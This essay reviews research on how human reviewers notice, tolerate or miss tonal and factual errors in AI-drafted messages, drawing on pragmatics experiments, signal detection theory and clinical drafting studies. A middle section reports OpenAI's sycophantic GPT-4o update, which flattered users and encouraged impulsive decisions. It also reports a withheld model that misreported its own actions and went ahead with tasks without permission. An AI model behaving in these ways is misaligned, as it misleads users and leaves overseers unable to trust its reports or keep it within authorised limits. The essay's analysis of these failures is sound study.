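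The choice also affects how researchers score reviewers. If ten people in the employee's position read a draft and three find it cold, the draft is sound by majority vote, and a reviewer who flags it has raised a false alarm. If the company wants to avoid upsetting three bereaved employees in ten, the same flag is a hit. The reviewer's d′ and criterion can therefore both change even though the reviewer noticed the same things.

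There is a good case against giving every label equal weight. Some people don't pay attention. Festor and colleagues excluded 288 of their 931 original participants for failing to recall the task instructions correctly. Others don't know enough. For example, a majority vote among non-Iranians would get many cases of Persian politeness wrong. Supporters of expert standards can also point out that written criteria make judgements easier to explain and challenge.

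But experts disagree too, as the physicians' only moderate agreement on AI drafts showed. A practical way to tell taste from noise is to ask again and see whether the same people, or people with the same background, still object to the same wording. If they do, they are probably reacting to something real. A company that writes templates can then decide what share of unhappy recipients it will accept, and call in experts where the possible harm is serious. The manager's problem is simpler because he has only one reader, and it doesn't matter to her that seven out of ten people would have liked the draft.

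### The wording and the news that AI wrote it

Recipients may dislike an AI-written message because of its wording or because they learn that the sender used AI. Only a reaction to the wording is evidence of a tonal error. A study measures both reactions together if participants learn about the AI before they report how they feel.

Festor and colleagues separated the effect of the text from the effect of its label by putting true and false labels on advice from people and from GPT-4. The AI advice scored 4.02 out of 5 for overall quality and the human advice 3.58. The labels made little difference. AI advice averaged 4.13 when raters thought a person had written it and 3.91 when they thought an AI had, and the overall effect of the label did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. However, the selection of texts favored the AI, because GPT-4 had instructions to sound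 human and the researchers then chose the 50 AI texts that other people had found most convincing. The AI advice also scored no higher than the human advice on whether the author seemed to share the reader's feelings, which is what matters most in a condolence.

Other research has found a clear effect of the label. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* describes nine experiments with more than 6,000 people, who found AI-written replies more supportive and caring when they believed a person had written them. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, finds that people rate AI wording as more empathic than human wording, but rate the same text lower if they think it came from an AI. Who wrote a message may matter more to people when the message is for them. Participants in the nine experiments described an emotional experience of their own and received a reply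 to it, whereas Festor and colleagues' raters judged advice meant for somebody else, which is one likely reason the results differ.

Personal messages are also evidence about the sender. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, studied how an AI label changes that evidence. In their first experiment, 119 people imagined receiving an apology or a message of blame from a friend called John after a neighbourhood event went badly. Some saw a note that John had written parts of it with AI. They then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write that way. Khadpe and colleagues turned the two ratings into a score:

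evidence of warmth = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating)

Ratings of 8 and 2 give 0.8, which is strong evidence that the sender is warm, while ratings of 5 and 5 give 0.5, which is no evidence either way. The label made the apology weaker evidence of warmth and the blame weaker evidence of coldness. In a second experiment, the label made people rate senders who thanked or apologized as less warm, but not senders who boasted or blamed.

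Readers' comments also fit this. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), some readers said that a text they had liked lost its warmth once they learned of the AI's role. One wrote of a letter of encouragement, "I just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice". Stock phrases alone can't explain such reactions, because people happily accept printed sympathy cards. Everyday Sociology Blog's *When Is Emotion “Real”?* (2026) suggests that people accept these cards because they assume a human wrote the verse.

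Research on managers' emails shows the same split between message and sender. Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman showed 1,100 professionals emails from managers and, as USC Marshall explains, highlighted the parts that AI had written or edited. University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that readers found the emails professional but had less trust in managers who used AI for more than light help. Because the readers could see the highlighting, their loss of trust doesn't show that anything was wrong with the wording.

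In everyday life, nobody highlights the AI's sentences for the recipient. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested how people judge the senders of messages that ChatGPT had drafted and the researchers had revised. More than 1,300 Americans took part, according to Molnar's account for the University of Michigan. Some knew that an AI had written the message, some believed that a person had, some knew that it could be either, and some received no information. People who knew about the AI judged the sender more harshly. Those who received no information mostly didn't consider that an AI might have written the message, even if they used AI for their own writing. They formed positive impressions of the sender, as Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*.

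If nobody tells the employee that a machine wrote "Please confirm your return date in writing", she will probably assume that her manager chose those words himself. A cold draft therefore reflects badly on him, just as a warm and well-judged one reflects well. If she knew that a machine had written the sentence, she might take it as weaker evidence of what he thinks of her, although she could resent his leaving the condolences to a machine.

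## Noticing an error without reporting it

The manager who sends his bereaved colleague the stiff AI draft may have noticed that it was stiff. He may have thought "Please confirm your return date in writing" was a bit much, but sent it anyway because the reply was accurate and he had forty other messages to answer. That would be pragmatic tolerance. He would already know how she will read the line, so teaching him that would not correct the problem.

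### Right, wrong and the middle strawberry

The idea of pragmatic tolerance comes from research on children. Children under seven often accept statements like "Some giraffes have long necks", and many researchers had concluded that they can't yet infer "not all" from "some". In *Pragmatic tolerance*, Katsos and Bishop (2011) argued that these children notice the problem but don't think it's bad enough to call the speaker wrong.

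In the first experiment, 20 children aged five and six and 20 Cambridge students watched short animations and helped a cartoon caveman learn English by telling him whether his answers about them were right or wrong. In one story, a mouse carried off all five carrots and none of the pumpkins. When the experimenter asked what the mouse had picked up, the caveman answered, "The mouse picked up some of the carrots." Other answers left something out. For example, when a dog painted a triangle and a heart, the caveman mentioned only the triangle.

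The children rejected only 29% of these incomplete answers, although they judged plainly false and fully informative answers almost perfectly. The adults objected to every incomplete answer.

In the second experiment, 18 other children of the same age and 10 adults saw the same stories but rewarded the caveman with a small, big or huge strawberry. The adults always gave the huge one for a full answer, the big one for an incomplete answer and the small one for a false answer. The children did nearly the same:

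| Caveman's answer | Small strawberry | Big strawberry | Huge strawberry |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 7.5% | 0% | 92.5% |
| True but incomplete | 10% | 87% | 3% |
| False | 97.5% | 0% | 2.5% |

Sixteen of the 18 children consistently gave incomplete answers the middle reward, and the other two usually gave them the smallest, so none of them regularly treated an incomplete answer as a good one. In a third experiment, 15 five-year-olds had to pick the picture that matched what the caveman said. They were right 83% of the time for "some" and 86% for "all", so they found "some" little harder than "all".

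The adults in the first experiment were sometimes lenient too. They hedged 12% of their objections to "some" and 33% of their objections to omissions, with remarks such as "yes, but he also painted the heart" or "half right, half wrong". None of them hedged about a false answer. If they had had to tick a box, some might well have ticked "right". The higher rate for omissions suggests that reviewers may also be lenient about reports like the agent's summary that left out the northern office.

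In signal detection terms, a right-or-wrong question makes people set a criterion, the point on a scale of wrongness beyond which they call an answer wrong. Most of the children seem to have set theirs between incomplete and false, so they accepted incomplete answers. A high criterion like this is not evidence that they were insensitive to the incompleteness.

However, a difference in criterion alone doesn't explain the averages, because it would leave d′ the same in both tasks. If any reward below the huge strawberry counts as reporting a fault, d′ is about 3.3 in the strawberry task and about 1.6 in the right-or-wrong task. Averaging probably explains part of the gap. In the right-or-wrong task, most children accepted nearly every incomplete answer and a few rejected nearly every one, and pooling people with different criteria lowers the calculated d′ even if they are all equally perceptive.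 Nobody can calculate d′ for a child who accepts everything, because that child's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both zero. For the same reason, the record of a reviewer who approves every draft can't show whether he sees the faults.

### A pause before "right"

Because Katsos and Bishop gave the two tasks to different children, they could not show that the same child accepts incomplete statements and also considers them worse than complete ones. In *Why some children accept under-informative utterances*, Veenstra, Hollebrandse and Katsos gave both tasks to 75 Dutch children aged four to nine. The children judged sentences about a basket by pressing a green or a red button. In the critical cases, they heard "In the basket, there is a ball" and then saw a basket containing a ball and a shoe. After about 20 minutes of other tasks, the children awarded strawberries for similar sentences about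 animals on a sofa.

Twenty children accepted all eight incomplete statements in the first task. In the second, six of them never gave an incomplete statement the top reward, seven always did, and seven were inconsistent. According to the paper's abstract, half of the accepting children penalised what they had accepted, which is roughly right if one leaves out the inconsistent group. The seven who always gave the top reward are the most likely not to have noticed that the statements were incomplete.

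The two groups also differed in reaction time. The six tolerant children took an average of 2.10 seconds to judge an incomplete statement and 1.39 seconds to judge a complete one, a delay of 709 milliseconds. The seven who seemed not to notice took 2.21 seconds for incomplete statements and 2.14 for complete ones, which is no reliable difference. The 22 children who rejected every incomplete statement had nearly the same delay as the tolerant ones, at 698 milliseconds. So the tolerant children apparently noticed the same problem as the strict ones but accepted the statements anyway.

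This result comes from very few children, and the statistical tests treated each response as independent even though many came from the same child. That makes the difference look more certain than it is.

### Correcting Bobby

Adults' leniency may depend on who they are judging. In *Social Context Modulates Tolerance for Pragmatic Violations*, Sikos, Kim and Grodner (2019) asked American adults online to imagine tutoring an eight-year-old boy who had written sentences such as "Some parrots are birds" in a biology test. Participants marked each sentence "That's right" or "Not quite" and could add a comment for him.

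Some participants read that Bobby was adorable and had a developmental disorder. Others read that he was obnoxious and had laughed after breaking a little girl's arm. The rest read that he was a bright boy from Brazil whose native language had no equivalent of "some". The 93 people in the analysis accepted 27.5% of the underinformative sentences from the adorable Bobby and 30.6% from the obnoxious Bobby, but only 13.3% from the Brazilian Bobby.

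In a second experiment, other participants had a third option, "That's wrong", which made "Not quite" the middle choice. Acceptance rates were now 24%, 22.9% and 19%, and the description of Bobby made no reliable difference. Sikos and colleagues conclude that the description affected people's threshold for accepting a statement, not whether they understood what "some" suggests. If it had changed their understanding, it should have affected their answers in both experiments.

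The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the first experiment, the overall effect of the description just missed significance (p = 0.076), and became significant only when the researchers excluded people who had misremembered the description. The difference between the two experiments was not significant either (p = 0.087). The descriptions also didn't work as planned. People liked the violent Bobby almost as much as the adorable one, and half of them remembered the violent one as "kind". They disliked only the Brazilian boy. His description also drew attention to the word "some", which might have made people better at noticing the fault as well as stricter about it.

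The comments are more persuasive. In the first experiment, 21% of the times people chose "That's right" for an underinformative sentence, they then added the stronger statement, such as "All of them are." They had accepted the sentence even though they had thought of a better one. When a middle option was available, this happened in only about 4% of acceptances.

Still, most acceptances came without any such correction, and adding a third option did not reduce them by much. Some of the people who accepted may have read "some" literally. "Not quite" may also have been gentle enough for most people with a mild objection. If so, few people were accepting despite such an objection, and a middle option would have changed few answers.

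### From one sentence to a whole message

People can evidently notice an underinformative sentence and let it pass. It is less clear how often reviewers do this with messages, because the participants in these experiments judged one sentence at a time with all the relevant facts in front of them. A hired rater who doesn't know about the finished budget tables has no way to notice that "some" is misleading, so she can't be tolerating it. The experiments also didn't test a cold tone or a misjudged relationship.

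A reviewer usually judges a message as a whole, so one stiff line has to outweigh several acceptable ones before he rejects the draft. That should make him more likely to tolerate errors he notices. But he can also edit, and changing a phrase is an easy middle option between approving and rejecting. The physicians who coded AI replies to patients were often willing to use a faulty draft, in many cases after heavy editing. They had recorded the faults themselves, so their willingness did not come from failing to notice them.

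Reviewers' role and confidence may also matter. The adults who helped the caveman were explicitly asked to correct him, and they were sure of their English. Katsos and Bishop describe an older study by Robinson and Whittaker in which six-year-olds received ambiguous instructions for picking out one of three toy figures. In 68% of cases, the children pointed to a "mystery man" to show that they didn't know which figure to choose. Yet in 80% of cases they then told the experimenter that he or she had said enough. Katsos and Bishop suggest that children may accept poor statements partly because they are unsure of their judgement of language. A junior employee who checks a draft for a senior colleague, or anyone who reviews in a second language, could have the same difficulty.

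Tolerance also depends on what the fault prevents people from doing. Davies and Katsos (2010) found that children and adults both rejected instructions with too little information more often than instructions with too much. A listener can't tell what "Pass me the star" refers to if there are two stars, but can still follow an instruction with an unnecessary adjective. Similarly, a manager would probably send back a revenue report that covered only three of four offices, if they noticed the omission, which is the difficult part. But "Thank you for reaching out" doesn't stop anyone from doing anything, so a manager could easily notice it and leave it in.

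### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Organisations can also let a fault pass after someone has noticed it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The flattery was a tonal error on a very large scale, but encouraging impulsive decisions went beyond tone because it was bad advice.

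OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review. The company trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

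*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. This helps explain why the buttons were risky. A user who has just described a business idea is not well placed to mark down a reply that calls it brilliant.

The update then went through these checks:

| Stage of review | What it covered | What happened |
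|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model feels to experienced staff who talk to it | Some testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

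OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone justified holding back an update that had scored well. It launched the update, and now calls that decision wrong. The rollout started on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

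### A fault without a test or a veto

The people in this account may have sensed the fault but lacked both a category to report it under and the authority to act on it.

The point about authority holds up well, because OpenAI already had a formal process for other dangers. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and bars deployment of a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A tester with evidence of such a harm could cite a written threshold, but one who found the model ingratiating had only an impression to set against good metrics. Lambert thinks researchers and engineers strongly tend to trust measurements over gut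 feelings, and that having so many measurements can make them think they have covered everything.

OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. The testers therefore had a category for the error, and there was a written rule against it, but the release process had no test that scored the model against that rule.

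The testers also may not have recognized the sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. They may have noticed the sycophancy and described it as a change in tone. Or they may have disliked something else, such as a chattier manner, and missed the tendency to endorse bad ideas. If they missed it, this was at least partly a failure of sensitivity, and giving the testers a veto would have helped only by luck. OpenAI's account doesn't include the testers' own words, so we can't tell from it which happened.

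Those testers did speak up, unlike the children who told an adult that unclear instructions were fine. The company set the high criterion, since it wanted stronger evidence than a few experts' unease before it would stop a launch.

With hindsight that standard looks too high, but OpenAI doesn't say how many testers had doubts, or how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Lambert says that models that seem odd are common, and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one. If testers find most new models slightly off, the company could learn little from their unease about this one, and routinely acting on such unease would have blocked many sound updates.

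The users' approval complicates the view that the recipient's reading is the best evidence of a tonal error, since these users were the recipients and they liked what they read. But flattery is a special case, because it works by pleasing the person who receives it. Someone who rates a single reply may also enjoy praise that would seem absurd after a week. OpenAI says its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. The update violated the standard in the Model Spec and, once millions of people had it, a community norm as well.

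A less charitable theory is that OpenAI wanted a more flattering model and withdrew it only because of the backlash. Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in the field believed this, but considers the episode a training and evaluation error. Lambert had talked with people who shape models' behaviour at several laboratories and found that keeping users hooked was not among their concerns.

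The testers felt uneasy about the model even though it wrote well, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its fluency misled anyone. The case therefore supports the fourth premise, that people notice some errors but nobody acts on them. It doesn't support the second, that fluency makes people miss errors.

### Release decisions since then

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception, hallucination and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, would give hands-on testing more weight, and would sometimes have volunteers try a model before launch.

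The promise about impressions is the hardest to keep, because OpenAI would have to give up a release that looks good on every metric it has. OpenAI did not write the Preparedness Framework, its formal framework for severe risks, for such cases. In May 2026, when it introduced a separate document on its legal obligations, it still described the framework as its foundation for managing "the most serious risks" (OpenAI, 2026).

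In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because of its behaviour. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, for The Wall Street Journal, that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking for permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

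The first of those faults is close to the pragmatic errors in agents' reports, although it can include plain falsehoods as well as misleading omissions. The decision suggests that how a model reports to its users can now stop a release, even when the model writes better than its predecessor. But OpenAI had tests for both faults. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one for staying within authorised limits and one for reporting its actions. The company therefore did not have to choose between its testers' feelings and its numbers, as it had to with GPT-4o in April 2025, when it had no such test for sycophancy.

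A poor result does not always stop a release, either. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 despite its worse record on mentioning obstacles. Altman's remark at the time shows that the company's leadership had also noticed a weakness in its manner. The release may still have been sensible, since an assistant that is unpleasant to work with probably does less harm than one that encourages a user's worst ideas.

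## Attention when errors are rare and drafts are many

The fifth premise is that people miss more errors when they check AI drafts all day, most of them fine, than when they can give their full attention to one important letter. Psychologists have studied three effects that could cause these additional misses.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect targets as they spend longer on a task. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when the person is well rested. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. All three could affect a reviewer on the same afternoon, but they need different remedies. A break may help a tired reviewer, but it won't make errors more common or reduce the reviewer's tendency to accept the machine's suggestions.

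### Long watches

Research on vigilance began in 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). In his best-known task, people watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the research, reports that detection had clearly declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour rest or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Payment also did little for the students who answered Moses questions.

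Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found a fairly large average loss of sensitivity, 0.71 on a standardised scale. Thomson and colleagues later argued that such losses may often be an artefact. People in these tasks already raise almost no false alarms. If they become stricter about what they report, their hit rate falls but their false-alarm rate can't fall much further, so d′, the measure of sensitivity, drops even though only their criterion has changed.

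Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to watch for words that named four-legged creatures. The other words all named everyday objects for one group, but for the second group some were lures that named creatures without four legs. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when the researchers counted every response. When they compared only the targets with the lures, people had become stricter but no less sensitive. Other researchers have disputed the argument, and Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every setting.

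People may also stop paying attention for short stretches. In a reanalysis of one large data set, what had looked like lost sensitivity looked more like these lapses. During a lapse, a reviewer working through a queue would approve a draft without taking it in. In the records, this would look like a stricter criterion for flagging, since the reviewer would flag fewer faulty drafts and fewer sound ones.

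### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and this low-prevalence effect doesn't depend on fatigue. In the experiment that established it, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Many real searches have even rarer targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that breast cancer screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

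One leading explanation is that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up searching sooner. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in fifty drafts might similarly give an odd phrase the benefit of the doubt and stop reading closely after the first paragraph.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the largest synthesis so far. It combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications between conditions where targets were rare (mostly 2% to 5% of trials) and conditions where about half of the trials had a target. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting a target was stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as a large effect. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which was not statistically significant. The shift in criterion was not reliably smaller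 for professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than for novices.

The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of about 140 eligible results because many publications lacked the necessary data. But the effect is consistent in direction and, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* observes, has proved hard to reduce.

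### One correct flag in nine

Reviewer A from the opening section flags 60% of faulty messages and 10% of sound ones. Suppose A now reviews 1,000 drafts, of which 20 (2%) are faulty. A flags 12 of the faulty drafts, misses the other 8, and also flags 98 sound ones. Only 12 of A's 110 flags are correct, or about one in nine.

At a prevalence of 10%, the same rates produced 60 correct flags and 90 false ones, so two flags in five were right. A's flags have become less trustworthy only because there are fewer errors to find.

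This could wear a reviewer down. Each flag means rereading the draft, perhaps rewriting it, and perhaps asking a colleague, who says it looks fine. Eight times out of nine, the flag is a false alarm. The eight errors that A passed cause no such trouble, because recipients who find a message cold rarely write back to say so. Since A learns a lot about false alarms and almost nothing about misses, A has an obvious reason to flag less.

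The table shows what happens if A follows that lesson and raises the criterion from about 0.5 to 1 while sensitivity stays the same. The last column shows the results for a reviewer who approves everything.

| | A's original criterion | A's stricter criterion | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 41% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Errors caught, of 20 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
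| Errors passed, of 20 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Sound drafts flagged, of 980 | 98 | 38 | 0 |
| Share of flags that are right | 11% | 18% | no flags |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 89% | 95% | 98% |

By the last row, the best reviewer is the one who does nothing. This follows from the theory. If a miss and a false alarm are equally costly, the criterion that minimises the total cost is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

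where p is the prevalence and ln is the natural logarithm. With p at 0.02 and d′ at 1.53, c comes to about 2.5, and a reviewer with that criterion would catch fewer than one of the 20 errors. So a shift towards approval doesn't have to be laziness. It is a sensible response to rare errors if nobody has told the reviewer that misses matter more.

Misses usually do matter more than false alarms. If a miss were 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion would be 0, and A would catch about 16 errors and wrongly flag about 218 sound drafts. Whoever runs the review has to decide whether a cold condolence message is 49 times as bad as a wasted minute before anyone calls a reviewer too lenient.

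Experiments support the idea that feedback drives the shift. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion moved about one standard deviation further when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In other studies, short blocks with many targets and full feedback made people more willing to report targets, and the change lasted after targets became rare again.

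Better AI drafts should make this problem worse, because they make errors rarer, but fewer errors would reach recipients overall. At a prevalence of 10%, A let 40 errors through in 1,000 drafts. At 2%, A lets through only 12, despite being stricter about what to flag. That improvement comes from the drafts, since A now catches only 40% of the errors, down from 60%.

### When a machine has already answered

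Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of the bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a standard diagnostic category. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

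| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestion was wrong in 30% of the later cases and the session was short, so neither rare errors nor a long session is needed to explain the result.

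The suggestions were categories with no prose, so fluency can't explain it either. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on polish and confident wording, which did not vary whether readers believed the advice came from a machine.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

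Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to reviewing AI messages. In a simulation, they gave 20 primary-care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained an error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in the name of a medication, another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

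For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with it adequately, according to epocrates' summary of the results. The average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. For each faulty draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent it unedited.

For each draft, 13 to 15 physicians left the error in, but only seven to nine sent the draft untouched, so at least four edited the draft and still left the error. An edit shows that a reviewer engaged with a draft, but it is weak evidence that they checked it.

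In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 75% agreed the drafts were empathetic. That was an opinion about the drafts in general, and Biro and colleagues did not plant any errors of tone, so the survey can't show whether the physicians would have noticed one.

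All four errors were inaccuracies or harmful omissions. The stomach-bug reply comes closest to a pragmatic error, because a parent who receives general advice about viruses will infer that there is no emergency. But the physicians needed medical knowledge to catch the error, and a sense of how the parent would take the message was not enough. Most of the physicians also missed a misspelled drug name, although people usually assume that reviewers catch surface errors and miss subtler ones.

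Biro and colleagues suggest that attention declined because most drafts were sound, and they also mention automation bias and overwork. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. Every physician worked from AI drafts, so the experiment didn't measure what they would have missed in a colleague's draft or left out of their own reply. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) contained errors, a far higher rate than in most experiments on rare targets, and 18 messages is a short queue. Some physicians may not have known the current vaccination guidance. With 20 participants and four errors, the exact percentages are uncertain, but a miss rate of two-thirds is too high to blame on chance.

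### What clinicians keep and what they change

Other studies of drafted replies more often measure editing, or opinions about it, than missed errors. In a 2024 study described by Mass General Brigham, six radiation oncologists answered questions from 100 simulated cancer patients and later edited GPT-4's replies to such questions. They judged that 58.3% of the AI's replies were acceptable to send unedited and that 7.1% would be risky for the patient if sent that way. The most common danger was a reply that failed to tell the patient to seek care urgently.

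The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the oncologists' own replies, so a draft influences what a clinician sends even after editing. The researchers point out that doctors often kept the educational material, perhaps because they found it valuable. The oncologists also didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each reply, and they thought a person had written 31% of the AI's replies, so trust in machines can't be the whole explanation. Any draft, including a colleague's, might have a similar influence.

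This study did not score tone. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists the study's measures as helpfulness, risk of harm, perceived efficiency, length and the kinds of content in each reply. Of the 23 studies in that review, nine rated empathy and only four rated tone or style. None sought the views of patients who had received AI-drafted replies during a pilot.

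The review also shows that clinicians in real clinics often ignore drafts altogether. Seven of the studies took place in working record systems, and in the pilots that reported average use, it was no higher than 20%. In one pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with minimal or no edits, compared with 35% to 45% in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, where physicians had been asked to work through the drafts. Clinicians who are free to write their own reply can discard a draft that seems wrong without recording why. Low use could therefore hide many errors that clinicians caught, or it could just mean that they prefer to write their own replies.

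In one pilot, some physicians complained that the AI drafts sounded overly nice, but examples of edited replies kept the AI's pleasantries while changing the substance. At least a few clinicians seem to have noticed a tonal fault that editing for content did not remove. It is unclear from the review whether the physicians who complained were the ones who kept the pleasantries, so the pleasantries may have stayed because physicians tolerated them or because their tastes differed.

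*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Like the earlier evidence, it reports low adoption in the live pilots, with nearly all drafts needing edits.

The largest data set comes from Dartmouth and consists of 146,000 past conversations between patients and clinicians. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) used about 144,000 of them to train models and the remaining 2,000 to build tests. The hospital did not use the models on live messages. This is easy to misread because Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* presents the work as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft physicians' replies.

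The researchers also did not observe clinicians editing. They used a specially trained language model to compare each AI draft with a clinician's reply and estimate how much the clinician would have had to add and delete. The best models would reduce editing by an estimated 25% to 26%. Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician would reduce it by only 24%. Competent clinicians evidently write quite different replies to the same message, so a draft that needed heavy editing was not necessarily faulty.

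Seegmiller and colleagues recorded whether a reply contained empathetic content, but did not score tone separately. They found such content in 94% of drafts from models without special adaptation and 85% of clinicians' replies. This measure doesn't show whether the empathy suits the patient, and the manager's draft would presumably count as empathetic because it contains "I am sorry for your loss". The models' clearest weakness was that they seldom asked questions. They asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of replies. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested telling her about changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

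Clinicians much prefer drafts from newer models. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had produced them. Drafts from Epic's built-in tool averaged 2.95 out of 5 for overall quality. Drafts from the hospital's own systems, based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and clinicians expected to edit them less. The study measured neither actual editing nor tone. If the higher ratings reflect fewer errors, reviewers will encounter errors less often and have more reason to trust the drafts. The laboratory work links both conditions to missed errors.

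### Does a wrong tone behave like a rare target?

Two reviewers can both look straight at "Thank you for reaching out" and disagree about whether its tone is wrong, whereas a double step on a dial or a weapon in a suitcase is obvious once someone has pointed it out. This ambiguity matters differently for each of the three effects.

The vigilance decrement probably transfers least well to reviewing drafts. The signals in classic vigilance tasks disappear after a moment, whereas a draft stays on the screen until the reviewer is finished with it. Klein and Feltmate report that the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline for signals that remain in view. A tired reviewer can still lapse or skim, but has as much opportunity to reread a sentence late in the day as early on, so the rate at which drafts arrive may matter more than the hours on duty.

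Experiments on rare targets are closer to review because the images, like drafts, usually stay in view. But people in those experiments know what they are looking for. When people sort items along a continuous scale, rarity can have the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues found that when one category became less common and people received no feedback, they widened the category to include milder cases. If very cold drafts disappeared from the queue, a reviewer might start to flag drafts that were only brisk.

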